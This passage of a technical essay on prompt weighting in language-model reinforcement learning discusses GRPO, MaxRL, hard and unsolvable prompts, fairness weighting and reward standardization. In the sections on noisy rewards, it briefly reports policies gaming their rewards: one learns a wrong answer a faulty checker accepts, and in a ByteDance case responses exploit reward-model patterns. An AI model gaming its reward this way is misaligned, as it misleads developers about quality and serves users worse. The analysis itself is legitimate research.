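The table gives both weights at pass rates of 10%, 50% and 90%. Linear-R and Uniform-R are schemes that Heckel and colleagues propose.

| Method | $h(p)$ | Weight on $\nabla p$ | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|
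| REINFORCE, RLOO | $p$ | 1, 1, 1 | 0.09, 0.25, 0.09 |
| GRPO | $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ | 3.33, 2, 3.33 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.3 |
| Linear-R, MaxRL with many samples | $\log p$ | 10, 2, 1.11 | 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 |
| Uniform-R | $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ | 11.1, 4, 11.1 | 1, 1, 1 |

Compared with a prompt the policy solves 50% of the time, one it solves 10% of the time has 36% as much effective weight under REINFORCE, 60% under GRPO and 180% under the logarithm. GRPO therefore gives hard prompts more relative weight than REINFORCE does, but still less than medium ones. The logarithm's effective weight is $1-p$, which equals the headroom.

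These figures show only the effect of the pass rate. The difference $g_1 - g_0$ also varies between prompts, and its length depends on how strongly the parameters respond to each prompt.

### Do harder prompts deserve more weight?

The clearest evidence for this weighting is Heckel and colleagues' TinyZero run on arithmetic puzzles, where Linear-R and two similar schemes finished about six points ahead of GRPO, RLOO and Uniform-R. At step 220, when accuracy under the slower schemes had levelled off, many puzzles still had very low pass rates, and GRPO and RLOO give such puzzles the least weight. Uniform-R weights all puzzles equally, including those the policy has almost mastered. Linear-R and the two similar schemes all gave easy puzzles less weight, which suggests that this mattered too.

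The advantage disappeared on models that could already reason. On MATH, a set of competition problems, every scheme raised accuracy from 0.38 to between 0.53 and 0.56. By step 90, hardly any of these problems had a low but nonzero pass rate, so the extra weight affected few of them.

Heckel and colleagues also ask which weights move one prompt from a starting pass rate to a target fastest. In their model, the pass rate rises at a speed proportional to $p(1-p)\,w(p)$. With a cap on the total weight over the whole path, the time is shortest when

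$$w(p) \propto \frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

This is GRPO's weight, and it is the best choice if training is limited by the number of updates. But a prompt with a pass rate of 1% needs about 100 responses to produce one success. If training is limited by the number of responses instead, the best weight becomes $1/(p\sqrt{1-p})$, which favours low pass rates much more. The result applies to one prompt at different points in its training, so it doesn't determine how much weight a hard prompt should have relative to an easy one when both share a policy.

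MaxRL was tested on a wider range of tasks. On ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, training can maximize the logarithm exactly, without sampling. MaxRL came close to that exact method when it had enough samples, while REINFORCE made little progress from its low starting accuracy. A transformer with 3 million parameters also learned to solve mazes from a supply of a million. With 4 samples per maze, MaxRL did better than RLOO did with 128, and with 16 it did better than GRPO did with 128.

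The gains in accuracy were smaller on language models. A 360-million-parameter model trained for up to 50 passes through GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. RLOO and GRPO peaked after about 10 passes and MaxRL overtook them at around 30, so the older methods were better for shorter runs. When models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters trained on about 50,000 mathematics problems, with 16 samples per problem, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO in single-attempt accuracy on four benchmarks. The difference was larger when the models made repeated attempts and a perfect checker picked out a right answer. The MaxRL models then needed between 2.3 and 19.2 times fewer samples to match the GRPO models.

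A developer can also give hard prompts more samples instead of a larger factor. Xiong, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforce-Ada*, take this route to the logarithm. If training keeps sampling a prompt until it gets a right response, it needs $1/p$ samples on average, which is the logarithm's weight. The extra samples also rescue prompts that would otherwise contribute nothing. A prompt with a pass rate of 10% fails eight times out of eight 43% of the time. (Xiong and colleagues print 19%, which is the figure for 16 samples.)

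The most successful version samples responses to each prompt until it has enough right and wrong ones, then trains on only four of them. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it scored 47.6% on a set of mathematics benchmarks, against 45.3% for GRPO with 4 samples and 47.3% for GRPO with 16. Each step took 2.8 times as long as with 4-sample GRPO. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the score rose from 53.3% to 54.6%, and each step took 1.6 times as long.

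These results support adaptive sampling more than they support favouring hard prompts. The version that stops after enough correct responses is closer to the logarithm, and it scored only 46.1% on the smaller model. The balanced version did better, especially late in training, when many of its extra samples went to finding rare mistakes on easy prompts.

### Choosing prompts by reward spread

Leng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MMR1*, select prompts by the variance of their rewards instead. Their *variance–progress theorem* says that one sufficiently small step of size $\eta$ on a prompt raises its expected reward by at least

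$$\frac{\eta\, c_{\min}}{4}\,\operatorname{Var}(r)$$

The proof assumes most of this link between learning signal and return. Its premise is that the squared length of a prompt's gradient is at least $c_{\min}$ times its reward variance. In the model with one parameter per prompt, a prompt with pass rate $p$ has a squared gradient of $(p(1-p))^2$ and a reward variance of $p(1-p)$. Their ratio is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at a pass rate of 50% and about 0.01 at 1%. It approaches zero as the pass rate does, so no positive $c_{\min}$ works for all pass rates. The theorem also covers only the gain from one step on the prompt that supplied the gradient.

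To test the idea, Leng and colleagues trained models that read images and text on about 15,000 mathematics and logic problems. They drew half of each batch at random and the other half with probabilities based on $p(1-p)$ and on how varied the responses were. A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 52.9 over five benchmarks, compared with 51.8 for ordinary GRPO. When they varied the method's settings, the average ranged from 50.9 to 52.3. About three quarters of these settings did no better than ordinary GRPO, so the gain of 1.1 points is weak evidence. Wu and colleagues' experiment is evidence against the idea, because sampling tasks with larger gradients usually lowered accuracy.

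### When hard prompts don't help

Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Role of Difficult Prompts in Self-Play Preference Optimization* that removing hard prompts can improve training. In their set-up, the policy writes five responses to each prompt, a reward model picks the best and worst, and the policy trains on that pair with DPO. They ranked about 61,000 general prompts by the average reward of ten responses and treated a low average as a sign of difficulty.

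Training Tülu, an 8-billion-parameter policy, on the hardest quarter of the prompts gave a win rate of 24.2% on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, while training it on equally many easier prompts gave 29.5%. Removing the hardest 30% from the full set raised the win rate from 34.4% to 36.9%, but removing 30% at random lowered it to 33.5%. Removing half the prompts worked best for a second model, Mistral. A stronger model of the same size as Tülu learned almost equally well from hard and easy prompts.

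Xiao and colleagues tried to get better answers to the hard prompts by choosing the best of 20 responses instead of 5, and by borrowing responses from a much larger model, but neither clearly improved the results. They conclude that the limit is what the policy can learn. If so, a prompt's room for improvement is a poor guide to how much the policy will gain from training on it, since the prompts with the lowest rewards had the most room to improve.

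One reason to treat the result with caution is that comparisons within a prompt can't determine the offset of its rewards, so a low average may reflect the offset rather than difficulty. A second reward model ranked the prompts similarly, which shows that the ranking isn't random but not that it measures difficulty. On Tülu, the 30% cut was also the best of several tried on AlpacaEval 2 itself, and it raised the win rate on another benchmark, Arena-Hard, by only 0.6 points. The result also comes from DPO on pairs, whereas the logarithm did well in runs where a program checked every answer.

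**Unsolvable prompts.** A contradictory problem, or one with a wrong answer in the key, appears to have the most room to improve, but training on it gains nothing. In theory, the logarithm handles such prompts badly, since $\log 0$ is minus infinity. In practice, the effect depends on what the algorithm does when every sampled response fails. In this case Linear-R lowers the probability of all the sampled responses, while MaxRL skips the prompt; otherwise they use the same formula. Linear-R's updates cancel out on average and add only noise if the prompt is truly unsolvable, but they free up a little probability for a right answer if it is merely very hard.

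Results are mixed on whether to skip failed prompts. On TinyZero, skipping them made a scheme similar to Linear-R less stable and less accurate. But when Heckel and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter base model on GSM8K, which started at 1.3% accuracy, failed prompts dominated the gradient, and the researchers had to skip those prompts for the first 50 to 100 steps. In the MaxRL experiments, skipping worked better.

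Filtering out prompts that look unsolvable can also discard some that the model could sometimes solve. Xiong and colleagues removed every problem that the starting model failed 16 times out of 16, but a problem with a 5% pass rate has a 44% chance of being removed this way. On one set of problems, their 1.5-billion-parameter model answered 26.5% correctly on a single attempt but solved 81.3% at least once in 256 attempts, so many of its failures were on problems it could sometimes solve.

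**Noisy rewards.** Suppose a checker wrongly accepts 2% of answers to a problem that the policy never solves. The problem appears to have a 2% pass rate, so its effective weight is 0.02 under REINFORCE, 0.14 under GRPO and 0.98 under the logarithm. If the mistakes are random, this weight adds noise. If the checker always accepts the same kind of wrong answer, the policy learns to give that answer, and does so fastest under the logarithm.

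Rewards can also rise quickly because the reward model's errors are easy to exploit, even if the responses don't improve. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a case at ByteDance. The researchers added five million new prompts to an original million and saw no improvement. On about 90% of the new prompts, the reward model rated the policy's responses above the reference answers. But when the researchers read the highly rated responses, they found that many were worse than the references and merely contained patterns that raise the score.

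They then kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest reward scores, because they considered these harder to learn and the reward model harder to exploit on them. Together with a schedule that started with programming and mathematics, this beat the baseline by 1.1 points on one of the company's own tests. In the work of Xiao and colleagues, by contrast, the policy learned little from prompts with low rewards.

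### Prompts with nothing left to gain

Improvability gives no weight to a prompt that the policy has mastered, but the policy can still get worse at it while training on other prompts. In *MCPO*, Liao, Gao and colleagues (2026) took the problems that an 8-billion-parameter model got right 16 times out of 16 during training on mathematics, and tested the model on them again after the next training step. Its accuracy on them had fallen to about 95% on average. By the end of training, problems it got right all 16 times made up roughly a quarter of each batch and contributed nothing to the update.

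Part of the drop would have appeared without forgetting. A policy that solves a problem 95% of the time has a 44% chance of solving it 16 times in a row. If pass rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, problems chosen for a perfect score would average 94% on a second test of the same policy. Real pass rates cluster near the ends, so the expected average is probably higher, but choosing problems this way could still account for much of the drop.

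Some of the drift seems real, since limiting it helped. When Liao and colleagues penalized changes to the policy's responses to mastered problems, accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 40.0% to 44.2%. Increasing the weight on problems that the policy mostly got right, without the penalty, gave only 40.4%. These are small differences on a test with 30 problems, but they suggest that developers should protect mastered prompts with a constraint or an occasional refresher, because no weight based on potential gains would protect them.

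### A target or a training schedule

The *target* of training is the measure by which a developer judges the finished policy, and the *schedule* is the set of weights used during training to reach it. How much the policy can still improve on a prompt should affect the schedule but not the target. Suppose two finished policies serve the same users equally well, but one would improve faster with more training. If that training never happens, the users have no reason to prefer that policy.

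With a target that counts frequency and stakes, the immediate value of a small step on prompt $x$ is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{c(x)} \sum_{x'} d(x')\,s(x')\,\big\langle \nabla_\theta V_{x'},\ \nabla_\theta V_x \big\rangle$$

where $c(x)$ is the cost of the step. This includes the effects on other prompts, and it can be negative when training on $x$ does more harm elsewhere than good. Headroom and reward spread are rough substitutes for it.

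Davis and Recht likewise see no reason to prefer any $h$ to the identity, which gives the plain average pass rate. They also note that if a policy is expressive enough to answer every prompt correctly, doing so maximizes the objective for any increasing $h$. In that case $h$ can affect only how training reaches such a policy. They compare choosing between GRPO and REINFORCE to choosing between two standard loss functions for classification.

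A policy with limited capacity can't maximize the pass rate on every prompt at once, so $h$ also affects which policy training ends with. Suppose 70% of prompts need a long answer and 30% a short one, and the policy has a single probability $\ell$ of answering at length. The average pass rate is $0.7\ell + 0.3(1-\ell)$, which is highest at $\ell = 1$, where it reaches 70%. The logarithmic objective, $0.7\log \ell + 0.3\log(1-\ell)$, is highest at $\ell = 0.7$, where the average pass rate is only 58%. Someone might accept that loss so that the smaller group passes some of the time, but their reason would be priority for the worst-served prompts rather than how much the policy can still improve.

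GRPO's arcsine also leads to $\ell = 1$ here, because it always gives equal weight to pass rates of $\ell$ and $1-\ell$. In other cases, it can give a different result from the average pass rate. For example, if two prompts are equally common and an update raises one from 50% to 56% but lowers the other from 5% to 1%, the average pass rate rises by one point. GRPO's objective falls, because the arcsine term rises by 0.12 for the first prompt and falls by 0.25 for the second. The term would also fall by 0.25 if a pass rate dropped from 99% to 95%, so the arcsine penalizes losses on prompts with the highest pass rates as much as losses on those with the lowest.

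Apart from fairness, there is one good reason to target something other than the average pass rate. If the deployed system makes eight attempts at each problem and a reliable checker picks out a right answer, the user benefits from a higher pass@8, the chance that at least one attempt is right, so the right function is $h(p) = 1-(1-p)^8$. A one-point rise in the pass rate adds about 3.8 points to pass@8 when $p$ is 10%, but less than a tenth of a point when $p$ is 50%. This target suits programming with good tests or mathematics with formal proofs, but not medical questions where the user gets only one answer.

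The experiments mostly treat the average as the target. Heckel and colleagues judged every scheme by single-attempt accuracy, and on TinyZero the weights closest to the logarithm scored highest. In such a case, a developer could use those weights early, while many prompts have low pass rates, and return to the target's own weights before training ends. The early weights would help the policy learn difficult skills, and the later ones would determine the trade-offs that remain when prompts compete for the same parameters.

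## Equal weight, and extra weight for the worst served

Frequency, stakes and improvability are all reasons for some prompts to count more than others. A developer who rejects these reasons, or can't measure these quantities, may prefer to weight prompts equally. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (Rosenfeld and Xu, 2026) describes equal weights as a value judgement too. In welfare economics, a planner chooses a weight for each person, and setting every weight to 1 means that a unit of utility counts the same whoever receives it. The developer also has to choose whether to give equal weight to prompts, users or groups of users, or to equalize influence on the update, and each choice leads to a different policy.

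### Counting prompts

The simplest rule, $w(x) = 1/q(x)$, gives every distinct prompt the same total weight, however common it is. It suits a developer who has a varied set of prompts but doesn't know how people will use the model.

The result depends on how the developer counts prompts, though. Suppose a training set contains a recipe request, a cover letter, a tax question and a translation, each with 25% of the weight. If the developer replaces the recipe request with ten versions that differ only in the number of guests, the set has 13 prompts, and recipes get 77% of the weight while each other task gets 8%. With a shared policy, the gradients of the ten versions point in almost the same direction, so they act much like one recipe request with ten times the weight of each other prompt.

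Removing duplicates solves this extreme case. For prompts that are merely similar, a developer could divide each prompt's weight by its total similarity to the set. If $k(x,x')$ is the similarity of two prompts, from 0 to 1, the weight is

$$w(x) = \frac{1}{\sum_{x'} k(x,x')}$$

where the sum runs over all prompts in the set, including $x$ itself, and training draws them equally often. Ten exact copies then count as one prompt. Ten prompts with a similarity of 0.8 to one another count as about 1.2. But someone still has to choose the similarity measure, and ten algebra problems that differ only in their numbers could be copies or useful practice.

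### Counting users and groups

Suppose 100 training prompts come from three people. Ann wrote 60 of them in English, Bob wrote 20 in English, and Juma wrote 20 in Swahili. The table gives each person's share of the weight under three kinds of equality. In the last column, the two languages have equal weight and prompts within a language count equally.

| User | Equal prompts | Equal users | Equal languages |
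|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 60% | 33% | 37.5% |
| Bob | 20% | 33% | 12.5% |
| Juma | 20% | 33% | 50% |

The argument for giving each user equal weight, rather than each prompt, is that people are the ones who benefit from good answers. Ann shouldn't count three times as much as Bob just because she sends three times as many prompts.

InstructGPT was an early step in this direction. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, took at most 200 prompts from each user ID, so no ID could supply more than about 0.65% of the 31,000 prompts in the reinforcement learning stage. They also removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt. They put each user's prompts entirely in the training set or entirely in a test set, so the tests measured how well the model served new users.

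These are crude ways to give people equal weight. Someone with 200 prompts still counts 100 times as much as someone with two. The cap also applies to accounts rather than people, so one person with ten accounts gets ten allowances, while a company that writes prompts for thousands of customers may get one. Removing prompts with the same opening can discard different questions that follow a standard introduction, and it misses requests repeated in different words. Little is published about training prompts, so outsiders can't tell how common such caps are.

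Equal weight for groups makes most sense when a group is small because the model serves it badly. If Swahili speakers get poor answers and stop asking, weights based on how many prompts they send or how many of them use the model will keep falling. A fixed share for Swahili stops that decline, but it also means that each person in a small group counts for more, as Juma does compared with Bob. As with recipes, the weights also depend on how groups are counted. If a developer splits English into British and American English, its share of the weight rises from half to two thirds.

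### Equal influence on the update

Even when two tasks have equal weights, one can change the parameters much more than the other. Wu and colleagues found large differences in gradient length between tasks that supplied equal numbers of prompts. Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026) identify another cause in *Multi-Task GRPO*. Tasks differ widely in the share of their prompts that give GRPO no signal because all the sampled responses earn the same reward.

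Suppose two tasks each supply 50 prompts to a batch, but 80% of the first task's prompts and 20% of the second's produce no signal. That leaves 10 usable prompts from the first task and 40 from the second, so the first supplies a fifth of the usable prompts instead of half. Ramesh and colleagues correct this by drawing more prompts until each task has its intended number of usable ones or they reach a limit on redrawing. If a fraction $\rho_k$ of task $k$'s prompts usually produce no signal, they multiply its sampling rate by $1/(1-\rho_k)$, up to a cap. In this example the factors are 5 and 1.25, which would give the two tasks equal numbers of usable prompts.

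The argument for this correction is that a weight has no effect unless it reaches the parameters. But equal influence isn't always desirable, since a task may produce little signal because the policy has mastered it. The correction also equalizes only the number of usable prompts, so tasks with larger gradients still have more influence.

### Removing each person's unit

When a developer adds up people's utilities, someone whose scale uses larger numbers has more influence. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, remove this advantage by rescaling each person's utilities so that the worst outcome is 0 and the best is 1 before adding them. They prove that this is the only rule that satisfies a set of weakened versions of Kenneth Arrow's axioms for combining preferences. Arrow had shown that no rule could satisfy his original axioms for combining people's rankings.

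Suppose only two outcomes matter, a good tax answer and a good recipe. Ann values them at 100 and 10, for a total of 110, and Bob values them at 4 and 2, for a total of 6. Dividing each person's values by their total gives 0.91 and 0.09 for Ann, and 0.67 and 0.33 for Bob. Each person's values now add up to 1, and Ann still cares ten times as much about taxes as about recipes.

Amartya Sen objected that other scales treat people just as symmetrically. For example, each person's utilities could be scaled so that the worst outcome gets 0 and the total over all outcomes is 1. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord compare several such rules and tentatively prefer *variance normalization*, which gives everyone's utilities the same variance. They write mainly about a person who is unsure which moral theory is right,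 where each theory has its own unit of value. They give two formal definitions of the idea that every party should have an "equal say", and only variance normalization follows from reasonable assumptions under both.

The two rules can give different weights. If good and bad answers are equally likely and independent, variance normalization gives Ann's two answers values of 1.99 and 0.20, and gives Bob's values of 1.79 and 0.89. Bob's total is now higher than Ann's because his interests are spread more evenly.

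The question isn't settled. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a collaborator of the three writes that their joint search for a principled rule failed "in a certain sense". The collaborator also notes that any rule of this kind can be manipulated by lying, unless it lets one party decide everything or ignores unanimous preferences. Ann, for instance, could get more weight on her recipes by pretending not to care about taxes.

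GRPO does the same calculation as variance normalization, but treats each prompt as a party. Neither the unit nor the offset of a prompt's rewards can then give it extra weight. But the moral argument for variance normalization does not apply to prompts, because it is about parties who are each entitled to an equal say, and Ann has one say across all her questions. Rescaling each question separately would give her recipe as much weight as her tax answer, although she cares ten times as much about the tax answer.

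Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord distinguish *narrow* normalization, which rescales within each decision, from *broad* normalization, which rescales across all the decisions someone might face. They prefer broad normalization, partly because narrow normalization can rank A above B, B above C, and C above A. GRPO's rescaling is narrow. A broad version for users would use one divisor for all of Ann's prompts, so training would need to record which prompts are hers.

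Rescaled utilities also depend on which outcomes are compared. Dhillon and Mertens start from the argument that this is unavoidable, because comparing the strength of two people's preferences requires information about other options. In GRPO, the other options are the responses the policy happens to sample. Four responses with rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 have a standard deviation of 0.5, so dividing by it turns a gap of 1 into a gap of 2. If the last response scores −10 instead, the standard deviation is 4.6 and the gap between the first and third responses shrinks to 0.22.

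### From equal weight to equal results

Equal weights don't guarantee equal results. Suppose policy P has pass rates of 0.9 for one group of users and 0.3 for another, while policy Q has pass rates of 0.6 and 0.5 for the same groups.

| Rule | P (0.9, 0.3) | Q (0.6, 0.5) | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.2 | 1.1 | P |
| Product | 0.27 | 0.30 | Q |
| Minimum | 0.3 | 0.5 | Q |

The rule based on the product is the *Nash product*, and the one based on the minimum is *maximin*, which economists associate with the philosopher John Rawls. All three rules belong to a family of welfare functions that Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) use in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*:

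$$W_\alpha = \left(\frac{u_1^{1-\alpha} + \dots + u_n^{1-\alpha}}{n}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

Here $u_i$ is the result for party $i$, and a higher $\alpha$ means a stronger aversion to inequality. At $\alpha = 0$ the formula gives the mean of the results. As $\alpha$ approaches 1 it approaches the $n$th root of their product, and as $\alpha$ grows without limit it approaches the minimum. In the example, Q overtakes P at an $\alpha$ of about 0.64.

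For $\alpha$ above 0, these functions are *concave*, which here means that the better a party's results already are, the less a further gain counts. The weight on a small gain for party $i$ is proportional to $u_i^{-\alpha}$. Under P, a small gain for the worse-served group therefore counts $3^\alpha$ times as much as an equal gain for the other group, which is 3 times at $\alpha = 1$ and 9 times at $\alpha = 2$.

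The *generalized Gini* welfare function sorts results from worst to best and gives worse results larger weights. With two groups and weights that add up to 1, Q beats P if the worse result has a weight above 0.6. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this function for agents that aren't language models.

An advantage of the Nash product is that its ranking doesn't depend on the unit used for each party's results. Multiplying the second group's results by 10 gives (0.9, 3) for P and (0.6, 5) for Q. The sum now favours Q and the minimum favours P, the reverse of before. The products are 2.7 and 3.0, so the Nash product still favours Q.

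The zero point does make a difference. Suppose the results for the two groups before training were 0.5 and 0, and we multiply the gains instead. P's product is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 and Q's is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so P wins. For learned rewards, a natural choice is to measure each prompt's gain over the reference model and maximize

$$\sum_x \log\big(V_x(\theta) - V_x(\theta_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

The offset cancels in the subtraction, and changing a prompt's unit only adds a constant, so the formula would remove both arbitrary features of learned rewards. But it is hard to use, because training starts at the reference model, where every gain is zero and every logarithm is minus infinity. The formula is also undefined if even one prompt gets worse. With pass rates and a baseline of zero, it becomes the sum of $\log p$ already discussed under improvability.

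A concave function gives extra weight to badly served prompts only if it acts on each prompt's average reward. If $h$ acts on each right-or-wrong reward separately, the average is $h(0) + p\,(h(1)-h(0))$, which is a straight line in the pass rate $p$, so they get no extra weight. Siddique and colleagues likewise argue that fairness requires maximizing the welfare of expected results, because maximizing expected welfare can't guarantee it.

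A developer also needs to know which party each preference came from. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which half the population assigns three answers rewards of 1, ½ and 0, and the other half assigns them 0, ½ and 1. The product and the minimum of the two halves' rewards are both highest for the second answer, which is the compromise. But if the developer pools everyone's comparisons, each answer beats each of the others half the time, so the compromise looks no better. Zhong and colleagues therefore learn a separate reward for each party and then combine the rewards. They take the list of parties and their weights as given.

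### Training for the worst-served group

Group distributionally robust optimization, or *group DRO*, is a way to train for the minimum. Its objective is

$$\max_\theta\ \min_{z}\ \sum_g z_g V_g(\theta)$$

where $V_g$ is the result for group $g$ and the weights $z_g$ are non-negative and add up to 1. For any given policy, the minimum puts all the weight on the worst group. In practice, training alternates between improving the policy and shifting weight towards groups with worse results.

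Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested this on classifiers that did well on average but failed on unusual groups. One dataset contained 162,770 photographs of celebrities, but only 1,387 showed blond men. Ordinary training and group DRO both reached 41.1% accuracy on the worst group of test photographs. The networks had fitted the training photographs almost perfectly, so every group's training loss was near zero and reweighting them had little effect. When training stopped early, worst-group accuracy was 88.3% with group DRO and 25.0% without it, while average accuracy was 91.8% with group DRO and 94.6% without it. A strong penalty on large parameters had a similar effect on the photographs but didn't help on a language task.

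Ramesh and colleagues adapted the idea to language models, with tasks in place of groups of people. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on number puzzles (Countdown), logic puzzles (Zebra) and pattern puzzles (ARC). When they trained strictly for the worst task, almost all the weight went to that task until another became the worst. Countdown got almost no weight after the early steps.

MT-GRPO gives more weight to tasks that have low rewards or have improved little in the latest step. A setting $\lambda$ controls how much the reward counts relative to the improvement. The method measures performance by the reward rather than the GRPO loss because the loss is similar whether all responses are right or all are wrong.

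They compared MT-GRPO with GRPO and with DAPO, a GRPO variant that replaces prompts that give no training signal. On nine tasks (easy, medium and hard versions of the three puzzles), MT-GRPO with $\lambda = 1.2$ scored 16 points higher than GRPO and 6 points higher than DAPO in worst-task accuracy. DAPO's changes would therefore account for about 10 of the 16 points. MT-GRPO's worst-task accuracy was 46.3%, while the best run that trained on the puzzle families one at a time reached 41.1%. Higher values of $\lambda$ reduced average accuracy, and lower values raised accuracy on hard tasks but lowered it on easy ones. On a 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics, science questions and ARC, MT-GRPO reached DAPO's final worst-task accuracy of 25% in 5.5 hours, compared with 13.3 for DAPO.

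*Chem-R* (2025) describes a simpler scheme for training a chemistry model. It measures the model's accuracy on each task before reinforcement learning, then samples tasks with lower accuracy more often.

Prompt-GDRO, introduced in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026), groups prompts by how often the policy solves them within eight attempts. It weights each group by its average loss, so a group doesn't gain weight merely by containing more prompts. In a small test on MATH problems, worst-group accuracy was 33.9% with GRPO, 37.7% with a standard form of group DRO, and 39.6% with Prompt-GDRO. In larger runs on mathematics, the chance of solving a benchmark problem within eight attempts rose from 50.7% to 55.7% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 62.0% to 67.6% for an 8-billion-parameter model.

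These gains may not come from helping the worst-served prompts. Late in training, Prompt-GDRO gave most weight to prompts that the policy solved within eight attempts 60–90% of the time, not to those it never solved. It also sets its weights from the GRPO loss, which Ramesh and colleagues consider unreliable for this purpose. The larger runs are therefore better evidence for adaptive weights in general than for maximin.

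Bakker and colleagues' experiment is closer to fairness between people. A 70-billion-parameter model wrote statements on political questions for groups of three to five people, and a reward model predicted how much each person would agree. The researchers combined these predictions into one score with a welfare function and chose the statement with the highest score. Changing the welfare function made no reliable difference to the average or the lowest agreement. Perhaps the candidate statements were too similar for the function to matter, or the statement that pleased most people often pleased the strongest dissenter too.

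### Objections and replies

With equal weight per prompt, a greeting counts as much as a question about poisoning. Equal weight per user avoids part of this problem, because each user's total can go mainly to the questions that matter most to them. But a user with a medical emergency still gets the same total as one who wants a limerick. Maximin over pass rates, which favours the user the model serves worst, doesn't help either, since that user may be a healthy chess enthusiast whose puzzles are too hard for the model. Favouring people who are badly off requires measuring how their lives are going, in addition to how well the model answers them.

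**Maximin can put all the weight on an unsolvable group of prompts.** If one of 100 groups is stuck at a 0% success rate, the minimum is zero whether the other 99 are at 10% or 90%. The product of the success rates is also zero in both cases. One remedy is to cap the weights. If no group can have more than 2% of the total, the objective becomes the average over the worst 50 groups, and the unsolvable group wastes at most 2% of the weight. Another is to measure how far each group falls short of what a specialist model could achieve on it. An unsolvable group then has no shortfall, but training a specialist for every group takes a lot of compute.

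The measured pass rate of a single prompt is also too noisy for maximin. If 1,000 prompts each have a true pass rate of 50% and are sampled eight times, about four will fail every time by chance, and maximin would give those four all the weight. It therefore has to be applied to groups of prompts large enough to measure reliably.

**Fair treatment is owed to users rather than to prompts.** Suppose ten users send ten prompts each. One policy fails one prompt from each user, while another fails all ten prompts from one user and no others. Both policies have 90 successes and 10 failures, so the sum, product and minimum over prompts are the same for both. But the lowest success rate for any user is 90% under the first policy and 0% under the second.

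Equal weight per prompt can be a reasonable substitute for equal weight per user when the developer doesn't know who sent which prompt, and the two are identical if each person supplies one prompt. Otherwise, weighting users equally requires a record of which prompts came from the same person, and some users may reasonably not want a developer to keep one.

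## Should differences in reward spread between prompts be kept or removed?

When raw rewards are used, a prompt with a large reward spread affects the policy more than a prompt with a small one. GRPO removes this difference by dividing each prompt's rewards by their standard deviation. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) notes that DeepSeek, which introduced GRPO, left out this division for DeepSeek-V3.2. Dr. GRPO, another variant, also leaves it out, to stop a problem's difficulty from biasing its weight.

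Whether to divide depends on where the spread comes from. Write each reward as

$$r(x,y) = a_x\,U(x,y) + b(x) + \varepsilon$$

where $U$ is how much the response is worth to people, $a_x$ is how many units of reward the prompt's scale gives to one unit of worth, $b(x)$ is the offset, and $\varepsilon$ is random error with standard deviation $\nu_x$. If the error is unrelated to the worth, then

$$\sigma_x^2 = a_x^2\operatorname{Var}(U) + \nu_x^2$$

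Rewards for a prompt's responses can spread widely because the responses differ greatly in worth, because the reward scale is stretched, or because the reward is noisy. If prompts differed only in the scale $a_x$, dividing by the spread would correctly put them all on one scale. But it also removes differences between prompts in how much their responses vary in worth, and it amplifies the noise on prompts where all the responses are about equally good.

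### Rewards with priorities built in

The best evidence for keeping the spread comes from research on self-driving cars. *Plan-R1* (Tang, Kan and colleagues, 2025) trained a small transformer (about 5 million parameters) to drive in simulation. The model picks half-second movements one at a time, much as a language model picks words. It first learned to imitate human drivers and then trained with GRPO on four sampled trajectories per scene.

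The researchers wrote the reward by hand. At each step it is a weighted sum of four scores: keeping a safe time gap to a possible collision (weight 5), comfort (2), obeying the speed limit (2) and progress along the route (1). If the car hits something or leaves the road, the reward for that step is zero.

After the imitation stage, nearly 80% of the groups of trajectories contained no safety violation, and their rewards differed only because of factors such as comfort. Suppose four trajectories in a safe scene get rewards of 1, 1, 0.98 and 0.98, while four in a dangerous scene get 1, 1, 0 and 0 because two of them crash. Standardization turns both sets into +1, +1, −1 and −1, so a slightly rough ride gets as much weight as a crash.

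Tang and colleagues therefore subtracted each group's mean but divided every group by the same constant. In the example, the crash then counts 50 times as much as the rough ride. The table shows the planner's scores before reinforcement learning, after GRPO, and after the version with a fixed scale. Higher is better.

| Score in simulation | Before | GRPO | Fixed scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding collisions | 94.83 | 93.87 | 97.32 |
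| Time to collision | 90.04 | 91.57 | 95.02 |
| Staying on the road | 94.64 | 96.93 | 97.32 |
| Speed limit | 96.57 | 99.65 | 99.45 |
| Comfort | 99.62 | 99.62 | 99.62 |
| Progress | 91.64 | 94.11 | 91.94 |
| Overall, other cars replay recordings | 85.61 | 88.65 | 91.23 |
| Overall, other cars react | 82.81 | 88.35 | 90.04 |

GRPO made the planner faster but slightly more likely to crash. The fixed scale removed most of the gain in progress but improved safety, which is the trade the designers wanted. The comparison gives only one score per method, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

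Some of the improvement may have come from the KL penalty. Tang and colleagues keep the penalty as a separate term with a coefficient of 0.1, so under GRPO the effective coefficient for each scene is $0.1\,\sigma_x$. In the example, that is 0.001 for the safe scene and 0.05 for the dangerous one, so GRPO holds the policy to its old behaviour 50 times more tightly in the dangerous scene, where it needs to change. With a fixed divisor, the coefficient is the same for every scene.

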